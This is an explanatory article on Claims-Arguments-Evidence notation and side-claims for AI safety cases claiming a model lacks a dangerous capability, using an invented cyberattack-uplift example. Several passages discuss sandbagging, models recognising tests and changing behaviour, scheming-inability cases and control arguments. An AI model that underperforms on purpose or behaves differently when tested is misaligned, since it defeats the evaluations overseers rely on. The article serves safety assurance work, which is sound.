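# Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation for arguing that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

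## Safety cases and the claim that a model cannot do something

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a notation for setting out, step by step, why a system is safe, so that a reviewer can check each step. The British firm Adelard developed it for writing safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system such as a nuclear plant's shutdown system or a North Sea oil platform is acceptably safe in a stated use. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been drafting safety cases for large AI models. Many rely on a capability-absence claim, which says that a model cannot do, or help someone do, a stated harmful thing. The evidence for such a claim is mostly tests that the model failed, and the hard part is showing that the model also lacks the capability outside those tests.

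### From reactors to language models

According to Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Britain's nuclear industry began writing safety cases for reactor designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957. Legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Other industries followed, often after disasters. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, though Rushby does not separate the effect of safety cases from other changes in those years. Engineers now also write safety cases in commercial aviation, car-making, defence, petrochemicals, railways and medical devices.

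Much of the thinking behind safety cases goes back to a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Detailed rules are based on lessons from past systems, so they work well only for new systems that resemble those. Under a safety-case regime, the developer chooses which analyses and tests to run but must explain why the results are enough to show that the system is safe.

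At first that explanation was written in ordinary prose. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for its emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the safety case found no good way to include the computers, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. But an argument written in prose could still be hard to follow. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who studied industrial safety cases, reported in 1995 that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument. Partly for this reason, diagrams of arguments, including CAE, came into use in the 1990s.

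AI developers had a similar reason for adopting the method. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in 2024 that each developer needs an argument fitted to its own system, because the field moves fast and developers take different approaches to safety. AISI uses the Ministry of Defence's definition, under which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. When AISI wrote this, Anthropic had already included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its policy for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had made one of its levels of protection a safety case tested by a red team, whose job is to find flaws in it.

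Some safety engineers think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason for the difference. Traditional safety cases start from a full list of hazards, whereas developers discover what an AI system can do only once they test it in conditions like those of its use. A developer can try to keep an ability out of a model by changing how it trains the model, as Feakins and colleagues suggest for weapons knowledge, but it still has to test the model to learn whether that worked.

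### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the problem of showing that a robber will not steal a diamond to sort the arguments an AI developer can make. An inability argument applies if the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, a control argument if he is in jail, and a trustworthiness argument if he is a free adult who does not steal. The paper adds a fourth kind, deference, in which a credible AI adviser vouches for the system, much as the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety.

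An inability argument is a safety argument that rests on a capability-absence claim and does not rely on safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a CAE template produced jointly by AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes such a system as not being capable of X "even absent any safeguards". In a control argument, the model could do X without safeguards, but monitoring or restrictions stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model can do X but will consistently behave well.

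The three kinds of argument fail in different ways. If a thief copies the model and runs it without its filters, a control argument no longer holds, but an inability argument should, because it doesn't depend on the filters. An inability argument fails if the model turns out to be more capable than its testers thought. Theft can still matter to an inability argument, because new software built around a model can make it more capable after release, and a developer who plans to watch for that and withdraw the model needs to have kept it secure. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for either secure storage or a margin wide enough that later improvements would not matter.

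An inability argument must also show that the harm requires the capability the model lacks, a step that is easy to overlook. Without it, even perfect evidence that the model lacks the capability does little to rule out the harm. Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. One branch holds that the model lacks either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that this would take. The other holds that severe harm requires both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reports a six-person team's review of the case in CAE, challenges the second branch by citing the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and involved no stealth.

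*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early AI safety cases would rely on inability arguments, because the methods for making them were relatively well established, and that inability would stop being the main argument as models crossed dangerous thresholds. Anthropic's decisions since then fit the prediction. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against helping to make weapons of mass destruction. It was not sure the model needed them, but it had not yet concluded that the model fell below the relevant threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold for automating AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule the threshold out. Inability arguments can still be made for weaker models and for particular abilities that strong models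 lack.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single recorded success proves that a model can find a certain software flaw. Proving that it cannot is harder, because the proof must account for every prompt, tool, piece of supporting software and further round of training that a user might try, and no finite series of tests can cover them all.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. Their best illustration comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Researchers on Project Naptime later gave the same model a new scaffold, software that supplies tools and organises the model's work, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100%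 with several attempts. A safety case that had cited the 5% would have been wrong, even though nobody had altered the model. The model is old now, but the lesson does not depend on its age. By October 2026, Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, could call it a "commonplace" that tests give only a lower bound on capability.

Part of the difficulty is what "can" means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts one philosophical account, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". On this account, a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because nothing in the test got it to try properly. Elicitation is the effort to make it do so, through prompting, tools, agent software or fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task). *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the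 elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. A model might also underperform on purpose, and the tester would see a low score without any sign of the reason.

The difficulty of showing that a model lacks a capability can be overstated. Hardly anyone thinks that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could cause a catastrophe, and its failure at tasks far easier than the dangerous ones is evidence that it couldn't. Clymer and colleagues call the gap between the tasks a model fails and the dangerous ones a margin of safety, and recommend measuring it by testing easier versions of a dangerous task. A safety case also doesn't always need a claim about all possible users. If the concern is misuse by people with little skill, the testers only need to be better than those people at eliciting the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle and think that testers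 can probably outdo amateurs, though perhaps not the intelligence service of a large state.

That relief does not extend to a model acting on its own aims, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case whose drafters list objections to their own argument. One unresolved objection is that a model aware of its situation could recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. The drafters see a strong case for removing the inability branch altogether and relying on control.

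### Claims, arguments and evidence

A CAE diagram has three kinds of node, with lines showing which node supports which. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines the three kinds as follows.

| Node | Adelard's definition | One of Adelard's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | a statement made in the argument "that can be assessed to be true or false" | "Unit testing is complete" |
| Argument | "a description of the argument approach presented in support of a claim" | "argue by considering safety of subsystems" |
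| Evidence | "a reference to the evidence being presented in support of the claim or argument" | "the hardware reliability analysis report" |

The writer starts with a broad claim at the top and supports it with increasingly narrow claims until a document can support each one. An evidence node usually summarises a report and links to it. The argument node is optional. Adelard considers including one good practice, but lets the writer connect supporting claims or evidence directly to a claim when the approach is straightforward or the audience knows it well.

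Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. The claim comes from the template by Goemans and colleagues. Plain CAE does not generally forbid leaving out the argument, but Adelard's condition is that the reasoning be straightforward. Reasoning about an attack that nobody has yet seen is hardly straightforward, so the complaint seems fair.

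In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out an account of how people justify claims in science, law and ordinary talk. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* how Adelard built on this account to develop CAE. For example, an engineer might claim that the wiring in a control room is safe. In Toulmin's terms, her grounds are the facts she starts from, such as an inspection report that the wiring conforms to an electrical standard. Her warrant is the general rule that connects those facts to the claim: wiring that conforms to this standard is safe in a room of this kind. If someone doubts the rule, she needs backing for it, such as the laboratory tests and fire records behind the standard.

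Adelard kept Toulmin's claims, turned his grounds into evidence, and combined warrant and backing in a single node called argument. It also drew on its own casework, particularly a 1980s assessment of the protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Combining warrant and backing simplifies the diagram, but the two can be wrong independently, and an argument node that merely names an approach may contain neither. CAE Blocks, a stricter method introduced in 2014, states the warrant explicitly as a side-claim, a claim that justifies the inference.

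Rushby regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate. In logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument has to accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin was thinking of disputes over ethics and taste, where people may not share premises, and he gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter. Rushby would restore it by making every step between claims strictly deductive and allowing doubt only about the evidence. On either view, someone claiming that a model lacks a capability still has to state the warrant, because a reviewer cannot dispute an unstated rule or check whether a conclusion follows from it.

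### An invented example

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver uses security skills to find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in a target system, so that software can mark the attempt. A human baseline is the score that people of a known skill level reach on the same tasks.

As a hypothetical example, a developer wants to release a model and claims that it cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, two of the grades of attacker that Goemans and colleagues use. Testers give the model 40 capture-the-flag tasks in finding vulnerabilities, and it solves 4. An apprentice solves 14 of the same 40. The testers also give the model one end-to-end task, which requires carrying out an attack from start to finish, and it fails all 60 attempts.

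In plain CAE, the developer's statement becomes the top claim and the test reports become evidence nodes. The argument node might read "argue by comparing the model's results with an apprentice's". This describes an approach, so a reviewer cannot judge it true or false. The missing warrant would be something like "a model that does this much worse than an apprentice on these tasks, and never completes the end-to-end one, cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level". Its backing might be a study in which scores on such tasks had predicted what people achieved with a model's help. The invented developer has no such study. Its figures come from the model and an apprentice each working alone, but its claim is about a non-expert working with the model.

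## The side-claim and what it does to an argument step

The hypothetical developer can repair its argument by adding the missing warrant to the diagram as a side-claim, which CAE Blocks provides for. A side-claim, if true, justifies the step from the evidence or supporting claims, called subclaims, to the parent claim directly above. Subclaims normally describe the system, while the side-claim describes how those facts bear on the parent claim.

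### The logical form

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write the relationship as one implication inside another:

side-claim → (subclaims → parent claim)

The arrow means "if … then", and "subclaims" means all the subclaims together. So if the side-claim is true, the parent is true whenever the subclaims are. This nested formula is logically equivalent to a flat one:

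(side-claim and subclaims) → parent claim

The two formulas are equivalent because they are false in exactly the same case. In elementary logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The nested formula is therefore false only when the side-claim is true and "subclaims → parent claim" is false, which happens only when the subclaims are true and the parent claim is false. The flat formula is also false only when the side-claim and the subclaims are all true and the parent claim is false.

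In the invented example, the step now has these parts:

- Subclaim: the model solves 4 of the 40 vulnerability-finding tasks, and an apprentice solves 14.
- Subclaim: the model fails all 60 attempts at the end-to-end task.
- Side-claim: no model that does this much worse than an apprentice on these tasks, and never completes the end-to-end task, can raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level.
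- Parent claim: this model cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level.

Anyone who accepts both subclaims and the side-claim has to accept the parent, so the step is deductive. A reviewer can probe it by supposing that the parent is false and asking which of the other claims would also have to be false. If a non-expert does reach apprentice level with the model's help, perhaps because the model explains error messages well enough for the person to finish work it could not finish alone, both subclaims are still true, since the scores have not changed. The side-claim must therefore be false. All the doubt about whether these scores are evidence about people working with the model falls on the side-claim.

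A reviewer might find that side-claim too large to judge in one piece. Bloomfield and Rushby describe repairing a step that has a gap by keeping the existing argument, using it to support a weaker claim, and adding the missing premise higher up. The invented developer's weaker claim could be that the model, working alone, performs below apprentice level. The missing premise would be that a person and a model working together do no better than the better of the two would alone. A technical non-expert also starts below apprentice level, so the top claim follows. The premise is now a single sentence about teamwork, and it looks doubtful because two people who each know half of a procedure can often complete it together.

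### Five blocks taken from real cases

Plain CAE requires none of this. Adelard's description of the notation does not mention side-claims, and even the argument node is optional, so an engineer can follow the notation correctly and produce only a claim with a few test reports attached. A reader who sees that a safety case is "in CAE" should check whether its writers also used the Blocks, which is where these requirements come from.

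Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived the five blocks by analysing how real cases were built. An assurance case is like a safety case but may concern security or some other critical property. They hoped to standardise how engineers present their cases, simplify the structure, and supply self-contained, reusable pieces. Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*, presented software for building cases this way and described the blocks as "archetypal CAE fragments".

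| Block | What the writer does in the step |
|---|---|
| Decomposition | splits a claim into parts and supports each part |
| Calculation | works out a value in the claim from values in other claims |
| Concretion | replaces a vague claim with a more precise one |
| Substitution | moves from a claim about one thing or property to a claim about a related one |
| Evidence incorporation | connects a piece of evidence to the claim it directly supports |

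Finding that engineers use a step in real cases doesn't show that the step is valid. Engineers often argue, for example, that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard on a list. This argument fails if the list is incomplete, or if two hazards that are tolerable separately are dangerous together. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect a decomposition over hazards to have a side-claim that the engineers have identified all the hazards and considered them individually and in combination. The evidence for it might be a record that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis.

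Limiting the writer to five kinds of step also helps the reviewer, who can recognise a decomposition and ask whether the list of parts is complete before reading about any of them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the limit helps the writer, since free-form arguments leave people with a "bewilderment of choice". Not every step needs a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, say that a step "usually" has one. If a claim is just two statements joined by "and", those statements are enough to establish it without a side-claim.

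### Why Assurance 2.0 asks for deductive steps

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter method built on CAE and the five blocks. They wrote that people often see assurance as an obstacle to innovation, and that existing cases had struggled with systems driven by machine learning. They proposed more rigour as the remedy, which they admitted was counterintuitive. In their later account of the method, a claim can no longer link directly to another claim. An argument node must connect them, with a written justification of the step, and the step should be deductive wherever possible.

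Many steps in existing safety cases are inductive, meaning that the subclaims support the parent claim without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that every such step "harbors an anonymous doubt". If the subclaims can all be true while the parent claim is false, some circumstance must make that possible. The argument depends on that circumstance being absent but doesn't state this as a premise.

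Their 2020 paper gives a small example in which engineers want to claim that a software test process is sound. They have three subclaims: the test procedure is sound, the software they tested is the software they will use, and the test oracle, which decides whether a test's outcome is correct, is sound. These subclaims are enough only if nothing else could spoil the tests. The side-claim states this condition, and it needs its own evidence, much as a list of hazards does. Without the side-claim, a reviewer could easily check all three subclaims and not think to look for a fourth threat.

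Naming the premise lets the developer look for evidence about it. It also lets reviewers work through a large case one step at a time, because each step then contains a definite assertion they can accept or reject. With an inductive step, a developer may try to make up for the gap by adding more and more reassuring material, but nobody can tell when there is enough because the missing premise hasn't been stated.

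The rule in the 2020 paper is that reasoning should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case will have gaps while a system is in development, and they suggest a placeholder side-claim for that period, "something missing here", with no evidence beneath it. This lets the work continue and reminds everyone that the step is unfinished. If a step still isn't deductive at the end, the writer should mark it as inductive and examine it with special care.

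A good side-claim often depends on knowledge from outside the case. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from a tutorial by Holloway, in which a teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim can drive him to a game. The argument that Tim is a safe driver has four parts: he meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. All four are sensible, but the argument also needs a reason to believe that they are the right four and that they are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would supply this with what they call a theory, a separate account of driving safety among young men that specialists develop and check. The case would cite the theory, and its side-claims would be that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

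The invented developer has no theory of how test scores relate to what people achieve with a model's help, and can't easily derive one from the model's design. Engineers can often explain why a shutdown system is safe by pointing to its design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that finding such reasons after the fact may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, because these systems lack the structure that could supply them. A language model developer can still look for regularities in how models and people behave, but would have to study many of both.

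### Assumptions, context notes and defeaters

Engineers sometimes call a side-claim an assumption, as Bloomfield and Rushby mention, but "side-claim" describes a claim's role in a step, whereas "assumption" describes how much support the claim has. In the later version of Assurance 2.0, a writer can mark any unsupported claim as an assumption, and that branch of the argument then counts as complete. Side-claims and ordinary subclaims can both be assumptions, but a side-claim with good evidence beneath it is not one. If the invented developer marks its side-claim as an assumption, it discloses the gap but leaves the most doubtful part of its argument without evidence.

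A context note explains what a claim means or how far it extends, and in plain CAE the writer puts it inside the claim node. The invented developer might use one to say which grade of attacker it means by "apprentice". That note defines a word but gives no reason to believe the claim. Writers can slip a side-claim into a context note without noticing. For example, "The 40 tasks represent the work of an apprentice" looks like background information, but it could be false, and the step would then fail.

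A defeater is a specific, recorded reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step may fail. The idea comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. Weinstock and colleagues later added undermining defeaters when they adapted the idea to assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the three types by what they challenge, as the table below shows with invented examples.

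| Defeater | What it challenges | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | a claim | In a trial, non-experts using the model solved 15 of the 40 tasks. |
| Undermining | a piece of evidence | The scoring software miscounted the tasks that the model solved. |
| Undercutting | an argument step | A non-expert and the model might together do what neither can do alone. |

The terminology has changed over the years. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby used "undercutting" for evidence that is too weak to justify a claim or has a gap in its connection to the claim. Readers comparing documents should therefore check which sense each one uses.

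Objections that a model was underelicited or sandbagging are undercutting defeaters, because they challenge the step from its score to its ability. They are easy to mistake for objections to the evidence, but the report that the model solved only 4 of the 40 tasks is accurate even if the testers gave it poor tools or it held back. Many of the hardest objections to a capability-absence claim are of this kind. In a plain CAE diagram with no argument node, a reviewer has to attach them to the claim or to the test report, although the fault is in the step between the two.

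A side-claim and an undercutting defeater often give opposite answers to the same question. For example, the side-claim might be that the list of hazards is complete, and the defeater that the list leaves one out. Developers can refute a defeater, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeating the defeater, and keep the refutation on record for later reviewers with the same worry. If the defeater is right, they can change the system or the argument, perhaps by strengthening the side-claim and finding better evidence for it. They can also accept the doubt as a residual risk, provided they do so deliberately and record it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a related method in which engineers try to show that a system is safe by refuting the reasons for thinking it unsafe.

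Even a successful defeater does not usually prove the opposite of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop Clarissa, a prototype software tool for Assurance 2.0, which gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. When someone attaches a defeater to a step, the claim above that step becomes unsupported until someone refutes the defeater. The parent claim also becomes unsupported if a subclaim or side-claim proves false. Calling the parent false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of reasoning that because A implies B and A is false, B must be false.

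This matters when a safety argument publicly fails. Suppose a study found that some low-scoring models do raise non-experts to apprentice level. The invented developer's side-claim would be false and its argument would fail. Its own model might still be unable to raise non-experts to that level, but the developer would no longer have its reason for saying so.

Defeaters that exactly negate a claim are an exception, and Clarissa lets a user mark a defeater as exact. For example, "the model can raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level" exactly negates the claim that the model cannot do this. Proving the defeater true shows that the claim is false, and refuting the defeater establishes the claim.

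### Is a side-claim only another premise?

In the flat formula, the side-claim is one more premise that has to be true, alongside the subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is "logically no different from the other subclaims". It has its own name so that people reading the diagram can see which premise connects the facts to the conclusion, and in their 2020 paper they draw it in a different position and colour from the rest. If the same premise were one more line in a list of test results, its logical role would not change, but readers would probably pay it much less attention.

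A deeper form of the objection starts from Toulmin's warrant, which is a rule rather than a premise. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows what can go wrong when people confuse the two. The Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in geometry but won't accept the conclusion. Achilles asks him to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this, and Achilles writes it down as a third premise. The Tortoise still won't accept the conclusion, because he has not yet granted that if all *three* premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles writes that down too, but the Tortoise can repeat the objection after each new premise, so the list never ends.

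A side-claim looks rather like the third premise Achilles writes down in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", which is that if the first two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. If the original step needed a side-claim to justify it, why doesn't the step with the side-claim added need another?

Whether turning a rule into a premise starts Carroll's regress depends on the kind of rule. "No model with scores like these can raise a non-expert to apprentice level" is a rule about models and people. It belongs among the premises because it might be false, evidence bears on it, and an expert on cyberattacks might know more about it than a logician. The rule that "if A then B" and "A" together give "B" holds for every subject, and no experiment on language models could count against it. CAE Blocks turns only the rule about models into a premise. The regress begins only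 when someone insists on adding the rule of logic as a premise too. A reviewer who grants the invented developer both subclaims and the side-claim but still rejects the conclusion is disputing the logic rather than any claim about the model.

There is also a practical regress, which takes more work to stop. A side-claim needs support, the support may take several steps, and those steps may have side-claims of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby end the chain by requiring every branch to finish in evidence or, exceptionally, in a calculation, unless the writer marks an unsupported claim as an assumption. Toulmin's critics can keep judgement out of the steps between claims, but where a branch ends in evidence, someone still has to judge whether the observations are strong enough to support the claim above them, because logic alone cannot settle that.

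### Proof-like form and uncertain premises

Natural language deductivism means reading an argument in ordinary language as an approximate proof. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term as a pejorative, to stress that this style does not adequately represent the informal arguments people use in debate. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the term "with pride" because they think a safety case, unlike a debate, should leave no credible doubt that could change the decision to use the system. An argument that only makes its conclusion likely does not meet this standard.

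The complaint still has some force, because a writer can make any argument deductive, however weak, by adding the premise "if these subclaims are true, so is the parent". A reader who sees a page of connected steps, each described as valid, may mistake them for something like a mathematical proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby's defence is that premises in a safety case are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, and that the conclusion is no more certain than they are. They also separate validity from soundness. An argument is logically valid when its claims fit together and every branch ends in evidence or an assumption. It is fully valid when reviewers also judge each step deductive and no defeater remains unresolved, apart from doubts the developer has accepted as residual. It is sound only when human evaluators also find the justifications satisfactory, the evidence strong enough and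 the remaining doubts negligible.

These distinctions answer the objection only if people use them. The invented developer could mark its side-claim as an assumption, draw the step properly and, by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, correctly call the argument logically valid, even though nobody had tested the most doubtful claim in the case. It could not honestly call the argument sound. A developer that reports only that its argument is valid gives the false impression of proof that critics of deductivism worry about.

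Carl Hempel raised a harder problem about scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it, someone is hammering one end flat, or any number of other things interfere. Hempel argued that such provisos raise a difficulty for how people understand and test scientific laws. If no one can complete the list, no side-claim that lists conditions can guarantee the conclusion, and every step is ultimately inductive. Capability-absence claims face the same difficulty, because no one can list every way of eliciting an ability either. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly admit that an argument covering every known hazard amounts to the claim that the engineers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, which is weaker than the claim that there are none.

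Calling the step inductive would not make the unknown conditions any easier to find. One trial with one low-scoring model could refute the claim "No model with these scores can raise a non-expert to apprentice level", whereas hardly any result could refute "These scores suggest that the model cannot help a non-expert". The first claim is probably too strong, but it gives a reviewer a reason to ask for that trial and the developer a reason to run it before release.

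## Decomposition and calculation: splitting a claim into parts

The invented developer's claim covers every way a model might help a non-expert with a cyberattack, which is far more than one test can cover. Developers usually deal with a claim this wide by splitting it. CAE Blocks has two blocks for doing so, decomposition and calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give both of them at least two subclaims, while every other step between claims has only one. (They have also added a sixth block to the original five, for defeaters that exactly negate a claim.)

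### Complete lists and safe combinations

In a decomposition, the writer divides a claim along an explicit list, such as a system's components or its hazards, and supports a subclaim for each item. The side-claim has to establish that the list is complete and that the parent claim holds for the whole if the subclaims hold for every item. Bloomfield and Rushby express the second condition by asking whether the claim "distributes over components". A house is empty if every room in it is empty, but a cupboard of bottles that are each safe on their own may still be dangerous, because it could hold bleach and ammonia, which give off a poisonous gas when they mix.

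A writer can often turn a combination problem into a completeness problem by adding the combination to the list. Bloomfield and Rushby do this for a system with two hazards, which needs one part for each hazard alone and one for both together. They add that a hazard might occur again while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. Such lists grow quickly, since ten hazards can occur in 1,023 combinations even without repeats. To keep the list short, the last part can cover "everything else". This makes the list complete by definition, but the developer then needs evidence about everything else.

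In some decompositions, each subclaim addresses the whole parent claim rather than a separate region of it. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers claim that a program contains no unreachable code and support this by testing the program and by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The side-claim is that the two methods together are enough and differ enough to catch each other's mistakes. The invented developer's results are of this kind, because the 40 short tasks and the end-to-end task both bear on the same claim. If the testers used the same agent software for both, one missing tool could explain both low results.

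Developers don't always write these side-claims down. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) often omit them for conciseness from their CAE templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, but they warn that a developer would have to state and justify them in a real application. A developer who copies only the diagram gets a list of parts without any reason to think it is complete.

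### Attack routes that nobody listed

A missing item does more damage to a claim that a model cannot help an attacker than to a claim that it can. The model can help if at least one route to an attack works with its help, so it cannot help only if every route fails:

not (route 1 or route 2 or …) = (not route 1) and (not route 2) and …

Suppose the invented developer splits its claim into finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them and moving through a network undetected, and shows that the model gives a non-expert no useful help with any of the three. A non-expert could still use the model to write messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords, so the parent claim could be false even though all three subclaims are true.

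Engineers usually argue that a list is complete by pointing to the method they used to draw it up. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that began in the chemical industry. A team of specialists goes through guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no", and asks what would happen if the system departed from its intended behaviour in each of these ways. The team then repeats the process, because the remedies it chooses can create new safety requirements.

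This method suits a misuse claim poorly because it assumes that harm occurs when a system departs from what its designers intended. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker may be doing just what it was designed to do for a defender. Records of past attacks are a better source, but they contain only routes that people have found worth their time. A model might make a route practical that was previously too tedious, such as reading millions of lines of old code in search of one error. A list of routes drawn from these records is therefore least reliable where a model differs most from a human attacker.

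### Failing every subtask and still helping

Even a complete list of subtasks doesn't settle whether the combination condition holds. Suppose the invented end-to-end task has only two subtasks, finding a flaw and exploiting it, and the model, working alone, fails at both.

| Subtask | What the invented model can do | What the non-expert can add |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | name ten suspicious functions, one of which is faulty | run the program on each and see which one crashes |
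| Exploit the flaw | write attack code that contains a mistake | run the code and paste the error message back |

The subclaims "the model cannot find the flaw" and "the model cannot exploit the flaw" are both true, and there are no other subtasks, but the non-expert and the model still complete the attack together. The developer can repair the decomposition by making the subclaims about the pair instead of the model alone, for example "a non-expert with the model cannot find the flaw", but must then test people as well as the model.

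An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so for a model working alone, the developer needs to prove only that the model cannot do one of them, such as exploiting the flaw. This is much easier than proving that it fails at every step. If a person is using the model, the argument also needs a side-claim that the person cannot get the missing step elsewhere, since people can buy attack tools, ask a friend or follow a published guide. The developer should therefore choose a step that is both necessary and hard to complete without the model.

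### Testing only the easiest scenarios

Testing every harmful scenario is expensive, so a developer may pick the easiest one and test only that. The idea is that a model that fails the easiest scenario will fail the harder ones too. The step depends on an ordering assumption:

for every harmful scenario, a model that can carry it out can also carry out the easiest one.

If this is true, the shortcut is deductive. It also relaxes the completeness condition, because a forgotten scenario does no harm as long as it is at least as hard as the one the developer tested. (With only one subclaim left, the step is no longer a decomposition by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition and is closer to a substitution.)

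There may be no single easiest scenario. Tricking an employee takes persuasion, while finding a software flaw takes skill at reading code, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. In that case the developer has to test every scenario that isn't harder than some other scenario, which here means at least one for each ability.

People also tend to rank scenarios by how hard people find them. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly but can't do things that any child can, and a language model's order of difficulty may differ from a person's almost as much. The invented developer could check this with results it already has. If the model solved any of its 4 short tasks where the apprentice failed, the order of difficulty may differ between them, and the developer should repeat those tasks to rule out luck. The developer's claim, though, depends on which scenarios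 are hard for a non-expert working with the model. A scenario that looks hard may be easy for that person if they lack only one fact and the model can supply it.

The assumption is safest when the developer creates the easy scenario by simplifying the hard one. Clymer and colleagues' advice to test easier versions of a dangerous task can work this way. If the testers switch off one of the target's defences and change nothing else, anyone who could complete the original task should be able to complete the easier version, whatever they find difficult. Failure on the easier version is then good evidence that the model would also fail the original, but it is little evidence about unrelated scenarios.

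### Calculation

A calculation block also has several subclaims, but they contain values, and the writer uses a formula to calculate the parent claim's value from them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the argument node to justify the formula, usually by citing a theory, and the side-claim to state the conditions under which it applies.

The difference from decomposition is easiest to see in a case that could be either. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by Barrett and colleagues, whose parent claim is that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within one week. It has three subclaims:

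- Monitoring detects any new kind of cyberattack within one day.
- The company updates its safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

Barrett and colleagues drew this as a decomposition, so a reviewer would ask whether detection, revision and removal are the only stages. The week in the parent claim is also the sum of three periods, 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days. As a calculation, it needs the side-claim that each period starts as soon as the one before it ends. If the company takes a day to decide whether its updated case still stands, the total is eight days and the parent claim is false, even if all three subclaims are true. A calculation also shows how much a change in one subclaim changes the result, whereas a decomposition shows only whether the parent claim is still supported.

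Sometimes the formula itself is in doubt. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include a "confidence calculation" step, which adjusts the confidence in a claim for doubts about its assumptions. The step's side-claim has to justify the method of calculation, which they describe as "very much a research topic". The formula for repeated attempts at a task is much better established, and the doubts are about whether its conditions hold.

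### Sixty failures

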